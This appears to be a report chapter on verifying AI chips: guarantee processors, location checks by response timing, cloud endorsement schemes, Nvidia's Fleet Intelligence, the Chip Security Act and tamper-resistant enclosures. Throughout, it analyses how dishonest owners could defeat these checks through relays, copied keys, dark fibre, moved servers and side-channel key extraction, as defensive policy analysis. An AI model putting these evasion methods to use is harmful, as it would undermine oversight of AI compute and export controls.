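The security processor that Petrie and colleagues would seal in beside the AI chip could also monitor the chip's work. Their proposal is called flexHEG, for flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, and Petrie and Aarne call the monitor a guarantee processor. In their stronger design, it sits at an "interlock", a point that all data and instructions must pass through to reach the accelerator, and an enclosure is meant to keep the owner from wiring around it. The processor checks the work against agreed rules and signs a certificate if it complies. It can also block work that breaks them, which an attestation alone can't do.

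The developer would declare each operation as it happened, such as multiplying two named blocks of numbers. The guarantee processor would recompute a random sample and compare its results with the declared ones. If 1% of the declared results are false, 500 random checks have a 99.3% chance of catching at least one. The processor therefore doesn't have to match the accelerator's speed. Petrie and Aarne suggest giving it enough computing power to recheck the work of one of the 192 main processing units on a Blackwell chip. But sampling only tests declared operations. To find undeclared work, the processor would have to compare the declarations with other evidence, such as power use, clock cycles and network traffic.

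#### Counting across chips

Adding up operations across a cluster is hard because some can be counted twice. In Petrie and Aarne's example, accelerator A performs 2,000 operations and sends its result to B, which performs 1,000 more and sends the result back. If each message carried a single running total, A would add B's total of 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000, although the two performed only 3,000.

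Their solution is to keep a separate entry for each accelerator and send the whole list with the data. The receiver keeps the larger of the two values for each entry:

| Step | Entry for A | Entry for B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A finishes its work | 2,000 | 0 | 2,000 |
| B receives A's list and finishes its work | 2,000 | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| A receives B's list | 2,000 | 1,000 | 3,000 |

Petrie and Aarne estimate that a list with a million entries would take about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the data accelerators normally exchange.

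A developer could still try to hide earlier work by saving a half-trained model, restarting the cluster and loading the model as if it were ordinary training data. To counter this, the guarantee processor would hash and log all data loaded from outside the cluster. The developer would have to either get an auditor to confirm where the data came from or wait before using it. If each run were limited to 10²⁶ operations and the wait were three months, a developer who chained ten runs together would spend more than two years waiting.

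This also limits the use of undeclared chips somewhat, because nobody could quickly move a model trained on them to monitored chips without an explanation. It has no effect on a run that stays entirely on chips without guarantee processors.

#### What the processor has to trust

The main advantage of a guarantee processor over Nvidia's attestation is that an inspector no longer has to trust the accelerator's firmware and counters. The processor can treat the accelerator as a black box and monitor what goes in and out. It would also control the keys for encrypted links between accelerators, so it would have direct evidence of which ones were working together, including across servers.

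These benefits depend on where the processor is located. Petrie and Aarne favour the network card, which outside companies could replace without redesigning the GPU. A network card handles traffic to the wider network, but GPUs in the same server or rack exchange much of their data over NVLink, which bypasses the card. On an H100, NVLink carries 900 gigabytes a second, compared with 128 for the connection that leads to the network. The card could try to monitor the rest by reading the GPU's memory directly, but Nvidia's confidential mode currently blocks such reads by outside devices, and a sophisticated owner might be able to falsify them. A monitor inside the GPU's package could observe more, but it would need the manufacturer's help and much faster circuits.

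The guarantee processor also has its own signing key, so the attacks on other roots of trust apply to it. An owner who copied the key could sign certificates for work that never took place. The designer or factory could add a backdoor, which Petrie and Aarne hope to counter with a public design and physical scans of randomly chosen chips. They also suggest using three processors from different manufacturers and acting on the majority result. This would probably suit rival governments better than relying on one supplier, but each extra processor is another component that could fail or be sabotaged.

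Control over updates matters as much as control over manufacture, because an update could change the rules or switch off the checks. Petrie and Aarne propose that the processor accept an update only if at least k of n named parties have signed it. With five parties and a threshold of four, no single government could change the rules, but any two could block an urgent security fix.

In 2025, Petrie and Aarne described a prototype that monitored power use, but the full interlock was still a proposal. They thought an outside team with $10 million to $100 million could deploy a version in two to four years if it fitted easily into existing hardware. Building the monitor into new accelerators would be more secure but slower. They estimated that such accelerators would displace unmonitored ones in frontier AI development 3.7 to 7.9 years after the manufacturer began work.

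## From the identity of a chip to its location

An inspector may know which GPU signed a report, and even what work it did, without knowing which country the GPU is in. Two methods can supply evidence of its location. In the first, servers at known places, called landmarks, measure how quickly the device answers. In the second, a data-centre operator signs a statement that a particular machine belongs to it. Nvidia is building the first method into a monitoring service for its GPUs. The US Congress is considering a law that would require some check against the diversion of exported AI chips.

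### The delay bound

A landmark sends a device a nonce and measures the time T until the signed answer arrives. In that time the signal covers the distance d twice, at a speed of at most v, and the device spends some time p preparing its answer:

T ≥ 2d/v + p

The verifier can't observe p directly. But if it knows the least time the device could need, p_min, it can rearrange the formula:

d ≤ v × (T − p_min) / 2

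Light travels through optical fibre at about two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum, or roughly 200 km per millisecond, so each millisecond of round-trip time allows at most 100 km between the device and the landmark. If an answer arrives after 12 ms and the verifier subtracts nothing for processing, the device is within about 1,200 km of the landmark. It is probably much closer, because cables follow indirect routes and network equipment adds delays.

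Around a landmark in Singapore, a circle of 1,200 km takes in most of Malaysia and parts of Indonesia and Vietnam, but not mainland China or the Chinese island of Hainan. An export office that only wants to know whether a GPU has gone to China could stop there. If it wants a smaller area, it can add landmarks:

| Landmark | Round trip | Greatest possible distance |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 12 ms | 1,200 km |
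| Kuala Lumpur | 5 ms | 500 km |
| Jakarta | 11 ms | 1,100 km |

The device must be inside all three circles. The Kuala Lumpur circle excludes Vietnam and Java, and the Jakarta circle excludes Kuala Lumpur. The remaining area includes Singapore, the neighbouring Malaysian state of Johor and part of Sumatra. The Singapore measurement does not narrow this area further, because its circle contains the whole Kuala Lumpur circle. A quicker reply gives a smaller circle, so one quick reply can narrow the location more than several slow ones.

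### Slow answers

An owner can always delay an answer, but can't make a signal travel faster than light. A 5 ms delay makes the circle 500 km wider, and the device's true location stays inside it. Response times can therefore show that a device is near a landmark, but not that it is far away.

A verifier should accept a location claim only if the owner is allowed to keep the GPU anywhere in the area that the response times leave possible. Suppose a smuggled GPU is in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km from Singapore, and its owner claims that it is in Singapore. Its answers to the Singapore landmark take at least 26 ms, which gives a circle with a radius of at least 2,600 km. Singapore is inside that circle, so a verifier who checks only whether the claimed location is possible will accept the false claim.

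That sets a fairly generous limit for a landmark in Singapore. Hainan is almost 2,000 km away, so any answer within 19 ms rules it out. For one in Hanoi, less than 150 km from the Chinese border, the answer would have to arrive within about a millisecond.

An owner who wants to hide a GPU can also ignore the verifier's requests. The verifier has to treat missing and slow responses as failed checks and investigate them, though many will have innocent causes. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, suggests also watching for a sudden change in a chip's usual response time. Such a change could mean somebody has moved the chip, or only that the data centre has changed its network connection.

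### Looking nearer than you are

The bound depends on the signal speed and the minimum processing time, both of which the verifier has to assume. If either assumption is wrong, a distant device can pass as a near one.

IAPS warns about dark fibre, spare cable that a company can use for its own traffic. Signals on it avoid the congestion and detours of the public internet, so a verifier who converts response times into distances using typical internet speeds could underestimate how far away a device is. For example, if ordinary traffic covered 60 km per millisecond of round trip, the verifier would take a 12 ms response to mean 720 km, but a device on dark fibre could be up to 1,200 km away. The verifier can avoid this error by using the physical limit for fibre instead.

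Radio signals in air are faster, travelling at close to the speed of light. To guard against an owner who uses a chain of radio links, the verifier would have to allow 150 km per millisecond of round-trip time. The 12 ms answer would then place the chip within 1,800 km, which still excludes Hainan, but the 19 ms limit would fall to 13 ms.

Processing time is harder to determine. Suppose a GPU normally takes 100 ms to sign an answer and the verifier subtracts the full 100 ms. If the owner gets the GPU to sign in 90 ms, perhaps by raising its clock speed or clearing its other work, the GPU can be 1,000 km farther away than the verifier calculates. Subtracting nothing is safe, but then the verifier can conclude only that a GPU next door to the landmark is within 10,000 km.

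A chip could avoid the delay of computing a signature by answering with a keyed hash, which is much faster to compute. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) proposes a firmware update that would give each chip a secret key for this purpose and a limited interface for answering landmarks. The verifier would still have to tie that key to the chip's certified identity.

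### The key or the chip

Timing helps against relay attacks. If an owner in Singapore forwards the nonce to a genuine GPU in Shenzhen, the signal needs at least 26 ms to get there and back, so an answer within 12 ms rules out such a relay.

The response time limits how far the key can be from the landmark, but it doesn't locate the chip if the key has been copied. A laptop holding the copy beside the landmark can answer within a millisecond.

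Avellar and Grunewald point out that an attacker who controls a landmark can also falsify its measurements directly, without manipulating the network. They add that a chip can answer only once it is installed and connected to a network, so the method can't detect diversion from a ship or a warehouse. A smuggler who takes GPUs before they reach a data centre doesn't need to fake an answer until the first one is due.

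### Tests on real GPUs

*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* reports the most detailed published results, from attempts to locate GPUs rented from cloud companies. The attempts for two of the machines used RIPE Atlas, a worldwide network of small measuring devices.

| Machine | Landmarks used | Smallest circle | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rented machine in Sofia | 30 | 3,168 km | Rejected nine false locations, but accepted Reykjavik |
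| V100 | 167 | 298 km | Within 270 km of the stated site, and rejected all 11 false locations |
| B200 | 168 | 79 km | Within 44 km of the stated site, and rejected all 11 false locations |

Accuracy depends mostly on where a verifier puts its landmarks, and the differences have little to do with the GPUs. The B200 happened to be in a region with many landmarks, and the nearest received a reply in 0.79 ms. An export office could improve accuracy by building more landmarks near the places it is concerned about.

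One further landmark in the B200 test reported a round trip of less than a millisecond, which was physically impossible given how far its listed location was from the GPU. The listed location was presumably wrong. The researchers looked for the largest set of measurements that could all be true together and discarded this one. This method works when most landmarks are honest, so a government would probably prefer to run its own.

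These tests timed the computer's network connection, not an answer signed by the GPU, so they don't rule out the relay between two machines described earlier. The cloud companies also weren't trying to cheat, so the results show how accurate the measurements can be when nobody interferes.

A test in which the GPU itself responds would be closer to what an export office needs. Avellar and Grunewald report that a rudimentary version already works on Nvidia's H100, though they give no figure for its accuracy. By either of two estimates, cost isn't much of an obstacle. Avellar and Grunewald estimate that developing the firmware would cost under $1 million and that a landmark network would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. The upper figure would buy about 400 GPUs at the illustrative price of $30,000 each. IAPS had earlier estimated that setting up a system and maintaining it for several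 years would cost less than $1 million.

### Precision near a border

Even an accuracy of 44 km can't distinguish Singapore from Johor, which is just across a narrow strait. IAPS compares three kinds of location method:

| Method | Typical accuracy | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite positioning such as GPS | 3 to 100 m | Equipment for faking the signals costs as little as $200, and reception indoors is poor |
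| Nearby phone masts and Wi-Fi routers | 50 to 500 m in cities | Relies on insecure public equipment, and the chip usually needs an antenna |
| Response times | 10 to 1,000 km | Needs many well-placed, secure landmarks |

The two precise methods rely on the device to report accurately what it receives, and IAPS advises against relying on them alone for AI chips. O'Gara and colleagues suggest newer satellite services for chips near a border. Galileo, Europe's counterpart to GPS, has a service that authenticates its signals, which makes them harder to forge. An owner could perhaps still record genuine signals at the approved site and forward them to an antenna beside the chip at another location. Timing could limit how far away the chip is, so combining timing with satellite positioning might work better than either alone.

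### When an operator vouches for a machine

Response times do not show who controls the building a machine is in. A machine 50 km from a landmark might be in a guarded data centre or a smuggler's warehouse. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach use the term "proof of cloud" for cryptographic evidence that a machine belongs to a known data-centre operator. They compare two designs: Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE) and Data Center Execution Assurance (DCEA), a protocol from the blockchain company Flashbots and its academic partners.

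POE is the simpler of the two. Intel's engineers published a detailed format for it in July. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) specifies what the operator signs and what the verifier checks.

1. When the operator installs a server, the server generates an identifier of 16 or 32 bytes, the Platform Instance Identity (PIID).
2. The operator reads the PIID with a tool that Intel provides, and signs a statement that links it to the owner's name. The statement has a start date and an end date.
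3. When a confidential virtual machine on that server requests an attestation, the hardware includes the PIID in the report.
4. The verifier checks the report's signatures back to Intel and the statement's signature back to the operator. It then compares the two PIIDs and checks the dates.
5. If everything matches, the verifier tells the customer who owns the server and who signed the statement, and the customer decides whether to trust them.

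The statement contains the owner's name but no address. A cloud company with data centres in ten countries could issue the same kind of statement from any of them, so a verifier who needs a chip's location has to get it from the company's own records.

In this format, the signer doesn't have to be the owner, which might suit export controls well. Bronk and colleagues let the customer decide which signers to accept. An inspector could visit a site, read each server's PIID and sign the statements, while keeping a separate list of addresses. But the PIID identifies an Intel server, not the GPUs inside it, so the verifier would still need one of the methods from the previous section to tie each GPU to its host.

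### Data Center Execution Assurance

DCEA, the protocol from *Proof of Cloud*, links a virtual machine to its server by comparing the virtual machine's attestation with a TPM's records. It works in two settings.

In the first, the cloud provider runs both the host software and a virtual TPM, which signs its record of the virtual machine's startup with a key that the provider has certified. A program inside the virtual machine compares this record with the one in the attestation and can send the verifier just the result, which the verifier can trust only as far as it trusts the provider.

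The second setting is for a customer who rents a whole server and installs their own host software. That customer might later offer a service to other people, who have no reason to trust the host software. The protocol therefore starts from a physical TPM in the server:

1. At startup, an Intel feature called Trusted Execution Technology measures the host software, including the program that acts as the virtual TPM. It stores the measurements in the physical TPM.
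2. The physical TPM locks the virtual TPM's signing key to those measurements, so that the key works only while the same software is running.
3. The virtual machine puts a hash of the matching public key in its Intel-signed report.
4. The verifier checks that the virtual TPM signed its report with that key, and that the cloud provider certified the physical TPM.

The main threat is an attacker who runs the virtual machine on their own premises and forwards its TPM requests to a genuine server in the cloud. According to Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach, the hash in step 3 reveals when a TPM report comes from another machine, and limits on response times make a long relay detectable.

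The researchers built DCEA on Intel servers in Google's cloud. AMD's confidential virtual machines currently lack the running record of measurements that DCEA needs. The researchers also gave a mathematical proof that DCEA resists a malicious host, but the proof assumes that the provider protects its buildings and certifies only its own TPMs. They justify this assumption by arguing that a cloud company caught tampering with its servers would lose more in reputation than it could gain. That is plausible for Google, but much less so for a small company that may have been set up to buy GPUs for a forbidden customer.

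### Who vouches today

Support among cloud companies is uneven. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, the essay by the Ritual engineer, finds that Microsoft signs evidence that a confidential virtual machine is running in its Azure cloud. Amazon signs the attestations for its own isolation system, Nitro, so those identify Amazon automatically. Google's Intel attestations contain no signature from Google. The engineer could download Google's published firmware, start it on a machine in a basement and get a report that looked the same as one from a Google data centre. (Google does certify its virtual TPMs, which is why DCEA can work there.)

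When the essay appeared, smaller hosting companies that rent out Intel servers, such as OVH, didn't vouch for their machines either. POE would let them do so on the same terms as the largest ones.

Another project, also called Proof of Cloud, has people confirm in person that particular processors are under a particular provider's control. This is the closest of these schemes to a treaty inspection, and nobody has to take the operator's word. But somebody has to check every processor separately, and the engineer doubts this can scale. The project plans to add DCEA's checks and later continuous monitoring, but neither was running when the essay appeared.

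### Moving an endorsed machine

All of these schemes record that a machine belonged to an operator at a certain moment. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach note that if a dishonest operator then removes the machine, it keeps its PIID and so continues to produce valid evidence from wherever it goes until the statement expires or the operator updates its inventory.

Intel's tool makes a statement valid for five years by default, though Bronk and colleagues recommend shorter periods. If an operator signed a statement for a server in January 2027 and sold the server in March, the buyer could have a valid statement until January 2032. The format has no way to revoke a single statement. The signer can revoke the certificate behind it, but this also cancels every other statement that relies on that certificate.

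Intel recommends a factory reset when a server changes hands. This would make the old statement useless, but a seller who wants to hide the sale won't reset the server. Shorter validity periods don't solve the problem either, since a dishonest operator can keep renewing the statement for a server it no longer has.

DCEA has the same weakness if the whole server leaves the building, because the processor and the TPM travel together. Timed challenges to the server could reveal a move to another continent if the owner hasn't copied the server's keys, but detecting a move across town would require an inspection.

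### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia announced its monitoring service in December 2025 and later named it Fleet Intelligence. In the announcement, Nvidia described the service as optional software that customers install themselves, and said that Nvidia GPUs contain no hardware tracking technology or kill switches.

The service relies on an agent, a small program that runs on the customer's computers and sends information about the GPUs to Nvidia. According to Nvidia's description of the finished service, the agent reports temperatures, power use and errors, and can't change settings. It also collects signed measurements from each supported GPU, daily or on demand, and sends them to Nvidia's remote attestation service. The agent's code is public, so customers can see what it collects.

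The service attests only Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs, though it also monitors Hopper GPUs. It is unclear why it doesn't attest Hopper GPUs, since they can sign reports in confidential mode. For an H100 or H200, Nvidia therefore relies on the agent's reports, which a dishonest owner who controls the computer could falsify by altering the agent. This is a serious gap for export enforcement because companies have been buying Hopper GPUs for years.

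The location feature is less well documented. Avellar and Grunewald, drawing on a Reuters report, write that Nvidia is developing a way to estimate a chip's location from communication delays with Nvidia's own servers, starting with Blackwell. NVIDIA's two announcements explain the signed measurements but don't mention a timed challenge, so there is no public answer to whether the GPU itself signs the timed reply. The answer determines how hard the check is to cheat:

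| Who answers the timed challenge | What the timing locates | What a cheating owner needs |
|---|---|---|
| The agent on the host | The computer that runs the agent | A computer at the approved site, connected to GPUs elsewhere |
| The GPU, with a signature | Whatever holds the GPU's key | A copy of the key |

In the first case, the timing and the signed measurements would both be genuine, but nothing would tie them together. In the second, the owner would have to extract a key from each GPU. Nvidia could show which case applies by publishing the protocol, which would also let outsiders check how much time it allows for processing.

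On 30 November 2026, Nvidia said it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. Neoclouds are companies whose main business is renting out GPUs. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the service already monitors more than 100,000 GPUs, and that Nvidia will keep visiting customers' sites to check that its products are where they should be. *Nvidia adds GPU tracking and a compliance chief before Huang faces Congress* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the records are used in audits by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that enforces export controls.

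The requirement came the day before Nvidia's chief executive was due to answer Congress's questions about Chinese access to its chips. It also followed new BIS rules that month requiring a licence to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. A sales executive at International Computer Concepts, a server company with a base in Malaysia, told Martin that honest customers there now faced another layer of compliance, but that the company would gladly install Fleet Intelligence if it helped them get approval.

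That reaction suggests the service may be good for checking companies that want permission to buy more GPUs, since they have a strong reason to report accurately on the ones they have. A smuggler has no reason to install the agent on stolen GPUs. The requirement could still make smuggling harder if a neocloud has to account for every GPU it bought, because any it diverted would be missing from the reports.

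### The Chip Security Act

A bipartisan group of eight members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. According to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025), the bill would require chip makers, before export, to include technology that verifies their chips' location. The House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously passed an amended version in March 2026.

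The amended text of the Chip Security Act is more flexible than the original description suggests. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes its main provisions. Within a year of the Act becoming law, the Secretary of Commerce would have to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips sent abroad. The mechanism must allow reliable verification, "to the maximum extent practicable", of whether a chip has been illegally diverted, using techniques that are feasible on the date of enactment.

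Under the Act, a mechanism can be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure. Periodic audits at the customer's site and location verification by response times both qualify. The Secretary could choose either, so even if the Act becomes law, response times might never be used to verify the location of any exported chip.

Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, compares the deadlines with those in the original bill:

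| Requirement | May 2025 version | March 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Basic security mechanism | 180 days after enactment | One year after enactment |
| Rule on reporting failed checks and tampering | 180 days after enactment | One year after enactment |
| Assessment of stronger mechanisms | One year after enactment | Two years after enactment |
| Stronger mechanisms, if the assessment favours them | The Secretary must require them | The Secretary may require them, within two years of the assessment |

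If the Act became law in December 2026, the basic mechanism might not be mandatory until December 2027, and stronger ones might not be mandatory until about the end of 2030. These are the latest dates, and the Commerce Department could act sooner.

The reporting rule may matter as much as the mechanism. Companies would have to tell BIS if, after a reasonable time for repairs, a check still fails to confirm that a chip is where it should be. This would stop an owner from quietly ignoring the checks. The Act would also let the Commerce Department keep a record of the location and user of every exported advanced chip. Rehman argues that this record should be compulsory because it would help combat smuggling and support a later treaty.

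As of 18 November 2026, Congress was negotiating the Act as part of the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act. Rehman expected the final text in December.

### The dispute over feasibility

The bill's supporters have said from the start that the technology exists. Before the bill's introduction, Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat and former physicist who co-sponsors it, told Reuters that much of the technology was already in Nvidia's chips, and independent experts Reuters interviewed agreed. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

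On 12 November, MIT Technology Review published an interview in which Foster said that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could implement chip tracking. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026) summarises the interview and quotes his account of their reaction: "yeah, of course we can do this". Nvidia didn't respond to the magazine's request for comment. Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) reports Foster's remark that the company never put anything in writing. The claim therefore rests on Foster's recollection, and he wants the bill to pass.

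Nvidia's own behaviour is better evidence. Eighteen days after the interview appeared, the company announced that foreign neoclouds would have to use what it calls a secure tool for verifying the location and identity of its products. This announcement, the H100 prototype and the tests on rented GPUs make it hard to argue that basic location checks are infeasible. The objection is even weaker against the amended text, which allows on-site audits as an alternative and requires only techniques that already work.

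It is fairer to criticize location checks as untested, because no published trial has had a well-funded owner try to defeat one on a GPU. Ansari similarly rates software location checks as possible in the near term, but says versions built into tamper-resistant hardware still need research. Software checks might be enough to catch a front company that resells GPUs and hopes nobody will look, but they would be less likely to catch a government willing to extract keys.

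Foster plans to go further in the new year with a bill that would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU. The GPU would have to verify the licence before it could connect. A smuggler can ignore a location check unless the GPU has to pass it to work. Such a bill would need chips that someone can remotely prevent from switching on, and in December 2025 NVIDIA was still assuring customers that it doesn't make them.

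## Physical protection, inspection and the cost of cheating

An owner usually has to open the hardware around a key, or bring instruments very close to it, to extract a key that software can't reach. Designers can make the device tamper-resistant, so that it is hard to open, or tamper-evident, so that it shows if someone has opened it, which helps only if someone later inspects it. They can also make it tamper-responding, so that it detects the attempt and erases its secrets. Banks and governments have long kept their most important keys in hardware security modules, small hardened computers that often combine these protections.

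### Coatings, meshes and sensors

The simplest protection is a hard coating. Entrust's *Physical Security*, a manual for the company's hardware security modules, describes a small module with epoxy over its electronics and a security seal on its case. The epoxy would also show marks from an attack, but an inspector can't see it without breaking the seal, and so has to rely on the seal.

A tamper-responding device often detects break-ins with a thin conductive track that winds back and forth across the inside of its enclosure. A circuit constantly measures the track's resistance or capacitance. If a drill cuts or shifts the track, the reading changes and the circuit erases the keys. The gaps between the loops have to be narrower than the thinnest drill an attacker might use.

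Other sensors detect light, pressure, or unusual voltages and temperatures. A sudden drop in temperature may indicate an attack, because cold memory keeps its contents for longer after losing power. Halak et al., in *Toward Autonomous Physical Security Defenses Using Machine Learning*, note that each type of sensor detects a specific attack. They also explain that designers put several chips in one protected box because building defences into every chip is slow and expensive.

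The sensors must keep working when the device is unplugged, so they need a battery. A PUF can avoid the need for a battery by deriving the key from the electrical properties of the mesh itself. Cutting the mesh changes those properties, so the device can no longer produce the key. But Petrie and Aarne point out that deriving a key may take seconds, while an active sensor can respond within milliseconds. An attacker might break in while the key is already in the chip's working memory, so they suggest combining a PUF with active sensors.

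Erasing the key stops a chip from attesting but not from computing, so a smuggler who only wants computing power could still use the GPU. Petrie and Aarne therefore consider making the chip destroy itself, for example by permanently changing millions of tiny links in its circuits. They also suggest that each device regularly send an "all OK" signal, so that a verifier will investigate when the signal stops.

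### What a certificate shows

FIPS 140-3, a NIST standard for devices that protect keys, has four levels. These are its main physical requirements:

| Level | Physical protection | What an attacker faces |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary production-quality parts | Nothing designed to stop or reveal tampering |
| 2 | An opaque coating or case, with seals or locks | Opening the device leaves marks |
| 3 | A strong case that erases keys when someone opens its covers | The attacker has to avoid the covers |
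| 4 | Sensors that detect penetration from any direction, and protection against fault injection | The attacker has to defeat the sensors before they erase the keys |

Laboratories check that a device has the required defences and that they work. An export office can't tell from the certificate or its level how much money or time a determined attacker would need.

In April 2025, Petrie and Aarne counted four devices on sale with Level 4 certificates, made by IBM and a company called Private Machines. HashiCorp's *Private Machines* describes one of them as the first cloud server to reach Level 4, under the previous version of the standard. Nobody has publicly broken these devices, but little is public about their defences, and Petrie and Aarne don't know how well the devices would resist an attack by a state.

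Physical protection doesn't help if normal use of the device can reveal its keys. In 2001, Cambridge researchers Mike Bond and Richard Clayton extracted a key from an IBM 4758, an older module whose hardware had a Level 4 certificate. They exploited a flaw in the banking software that ran on it, without opening the enclosure.

The chip inside can also leak its signing key. In September 2024, Thomas Roche of the French security firm NinjaLab published EUCLEAK, an attack on Infineon security chips, which he demonstrated on YubiKey 5 login devices. The chips sign with ECDSA, which requires calculating the inverse of a secret number, k. Infineon's code took slightly different amounts of time depending on k, and Roche could measure the differences with an electromagnetic probe held close to the chip. The attacker must have the device, open its casing, and use about $11,000 of equipment. A few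 minutes of measurements provide enough data to calculate the signing key later.

These chips had certificates under Common Criteria, an international scheme in which laboratories try to break a product. The flaw went unnoticed for 14 years and through about 80 of the scheme's high-level evaluations. Constant-time code prevents the attack, but owners of affected YubiKeys can't update them. Roche found the same flaw in Infineon's TPMs, the kind of chip that some schemes in earlier sections use to identify a server.

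EUCLEAK is a good argument for protecting a chip with several layers of defense. A mesh around the chip might have kept the probe away, even though the code inside was faulty. EUCLEAK also suggests that an inspector should treat a certificate as evidence that competent people have looked for flaws, but still plan for the possibility that they missed one.

### Heat, cables and repairs

A hardware security module can sit in a sealed block of epoxy because it uses little power. Nvidia's B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, about as much as a small electric heater. A designer can put a barrier between the chip and its cooler, but the barrier must be very thin and conduct heat extremely well. Otherwise the enclosure has to contain the cooler too, which means letting air or liquid through the wall. Petrie and Aarne suggest passing air through metal foam that leaves no straight path for a probe.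 For liquid cooling, a closed loop inside the enclosure could transfer heat to a second loop outside.

Data also has to cross the enclosure wall at high speed, and an attacker can tap the cables, so the device has to encrypt whatever leaves. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all NVLink traffic would take about 3% of an H100's computing power, and encrypting all traffic to its main memory about 11%. They counted operations rather than measuring a real system, and dedicated circuits could reduce the computing power needed. The difference between the two estimates is still a strong reason to put the memory inside the enclosure.

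Repairs may be the hardest problem, because every time someone opens a server, a dishonest owner has an excuse to break a seal. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s, the run stopped 466 times in 54 days, and Meta attributed 78% of the unexpected stops to confirmed hardware problems. Not every stop requires opening a server.

Larger enclosures make this worse. As an illustration, suppose each GPU has a 5% chance of needing a physical repair in a year:

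| GPUs in one enclosure | Chance that nobody has to open it in a year |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 8 | 66% |
| 72 | 2.5% |

An operator could include spare GPUs and leave broken ones in place. This is easier in Nvidia's 72-GPU racks, where every GPU connects to central switches, than in Google's TPU networks, which have to route data around a failed chip. An attacker who gets into a large enclosure gains access to every GPU in it. But large enclosures are quicker to design because they don't have to fit tightly around one model of chip. Petrie and Aarne note that in the extreme case the enclosure could be the whole data centre.

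Even rare false alarms add up across a large fleet. If 100,000 enclosures each hold one GPU and one in a thousand falsely detects tampering each year, 100 GPUs will lose their keys each year. If the enclosures destroy their chips instead, the owner loses $3 million a year at an illustrative price of $30,000 per GPU. A dishonest owner could also attack a chip and tell the verifier it was a false alarm.

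### The enclosure proposed for flexHEG

*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), an early memo, set the ambitious requirement that nobody be able to bypass the chip's checks, even by sophisticated tampering, without permanently disabling the chip. One option was a chip that destroyed itself if its protective circuit lost power. The memo offered this level of protection as a way to avoid human inspections altogether, and estimated that prototypes could be demonstrated by the end of 2025.

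The key-erasing enclosure that Petrie and colleagues proposed in April 2025 would hold the AI chip, its memory and the guarantee processor. The circuit that erases the keys can optionally blow fuses that disable the AI chip too. This circuit is separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely, which matters to a government that fears a rival might switch off its data centres.

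Petrie and Aarne's development plan starts more modestly, with a tamper-evident enclosure that could be installed in existing data centres within one to three years. They estimate that adapting existing methods would take 2 to 10 person-years. They suggest, as a rough guide, that developers would accept the whole flexHEG system adding 1–2% to costs in typical cases, 5% if regulation requires it, and 20% if it has high-level support.

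They also assess the stronger version, writing that states can probably defeat the best enclosures available today and that it is hard to estimate what each additional device would cost to break. Whether large-scale cheating would be worthwhile depends heavily on that cost.

### The SL5 security standard

AI companies have their own reason to want tamper protection, because a rival government might try to steal their models. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) drafted requirements for protecting the most valuable models. They assume an attacker comparable to 1,000 experts working for years, with a budget of up to $1 billion and access to a state's infrastructure.

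| Subject | Draft requirement |
|---|---|
| Tamper protection | Cover the computing circuits and memory as well as the root of trust, and protect chips during design and manufacture |
| Keys | Store them in a dedicated secure element that the host computer can't access |
| Tests before acceptance | Check on a sample of accelerators that memory isolation works, attestations are valid and unsigned firmware fails to load |
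| Inspection | Examine critical hardware before first use and periodically afterwards, using methods such as X-rays and electrical tests |
| Encryption between sites | Use two devices from different suppliers in series, each with at least a FIPS 140-3 Level 3 certificate |

The tamper requirement covers more than the key, because a thief who can read the model from memory doesn't need the key. But the draft lets each organisation choose its own mechanisms and sets no FIPS level for the accelerators themselves. It also describes a key embedded at manufacture, for instance in fuses, as the accelerator's "unforgeable identity", although anyone who could read the key from the fuses could forge that identity.

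Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that current accelerators fall short. On Nvidia's Blackwell, for example, memory isolation and code checks depend on the CPU's TEE. Their draft aims to make this level of security possible by 2028 or 2029, so they urge AI companies to approach chip makers while new designs can still be changed.

Much of the standard protects a company from outsiders. Nobody may enter the most secure areas alone, and everyone has to pass through two interlocking doors. Under a treaty, the guards at those doors might work for the government under inspection. But an accelerator that resists a thief with a billion-dollar budget would still be useful to an inspector, because it would also resist tampering by its owner. Petrie and Aarne expect commercial demand for model security to pay for some of this work.

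### Tests so far

Published tests on AI hardware are scarce. *Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs* (BSides Las Vegas, 2025) describes an attempt to develop a practical way to destroy chips in response to tampering. A licensed team ran eight tests with small explosive charges on Nvidia P100s, which are much older than current data-centre GPUs. Four tests destroyed the chip, one knocked it loose, and three were ineffective. The speaker considers the approach cheap and ready to use, but the results are too mixed to support that. Data centres would also need permits, trained staff and a way to protect technicians if a false alarm set off a charge.

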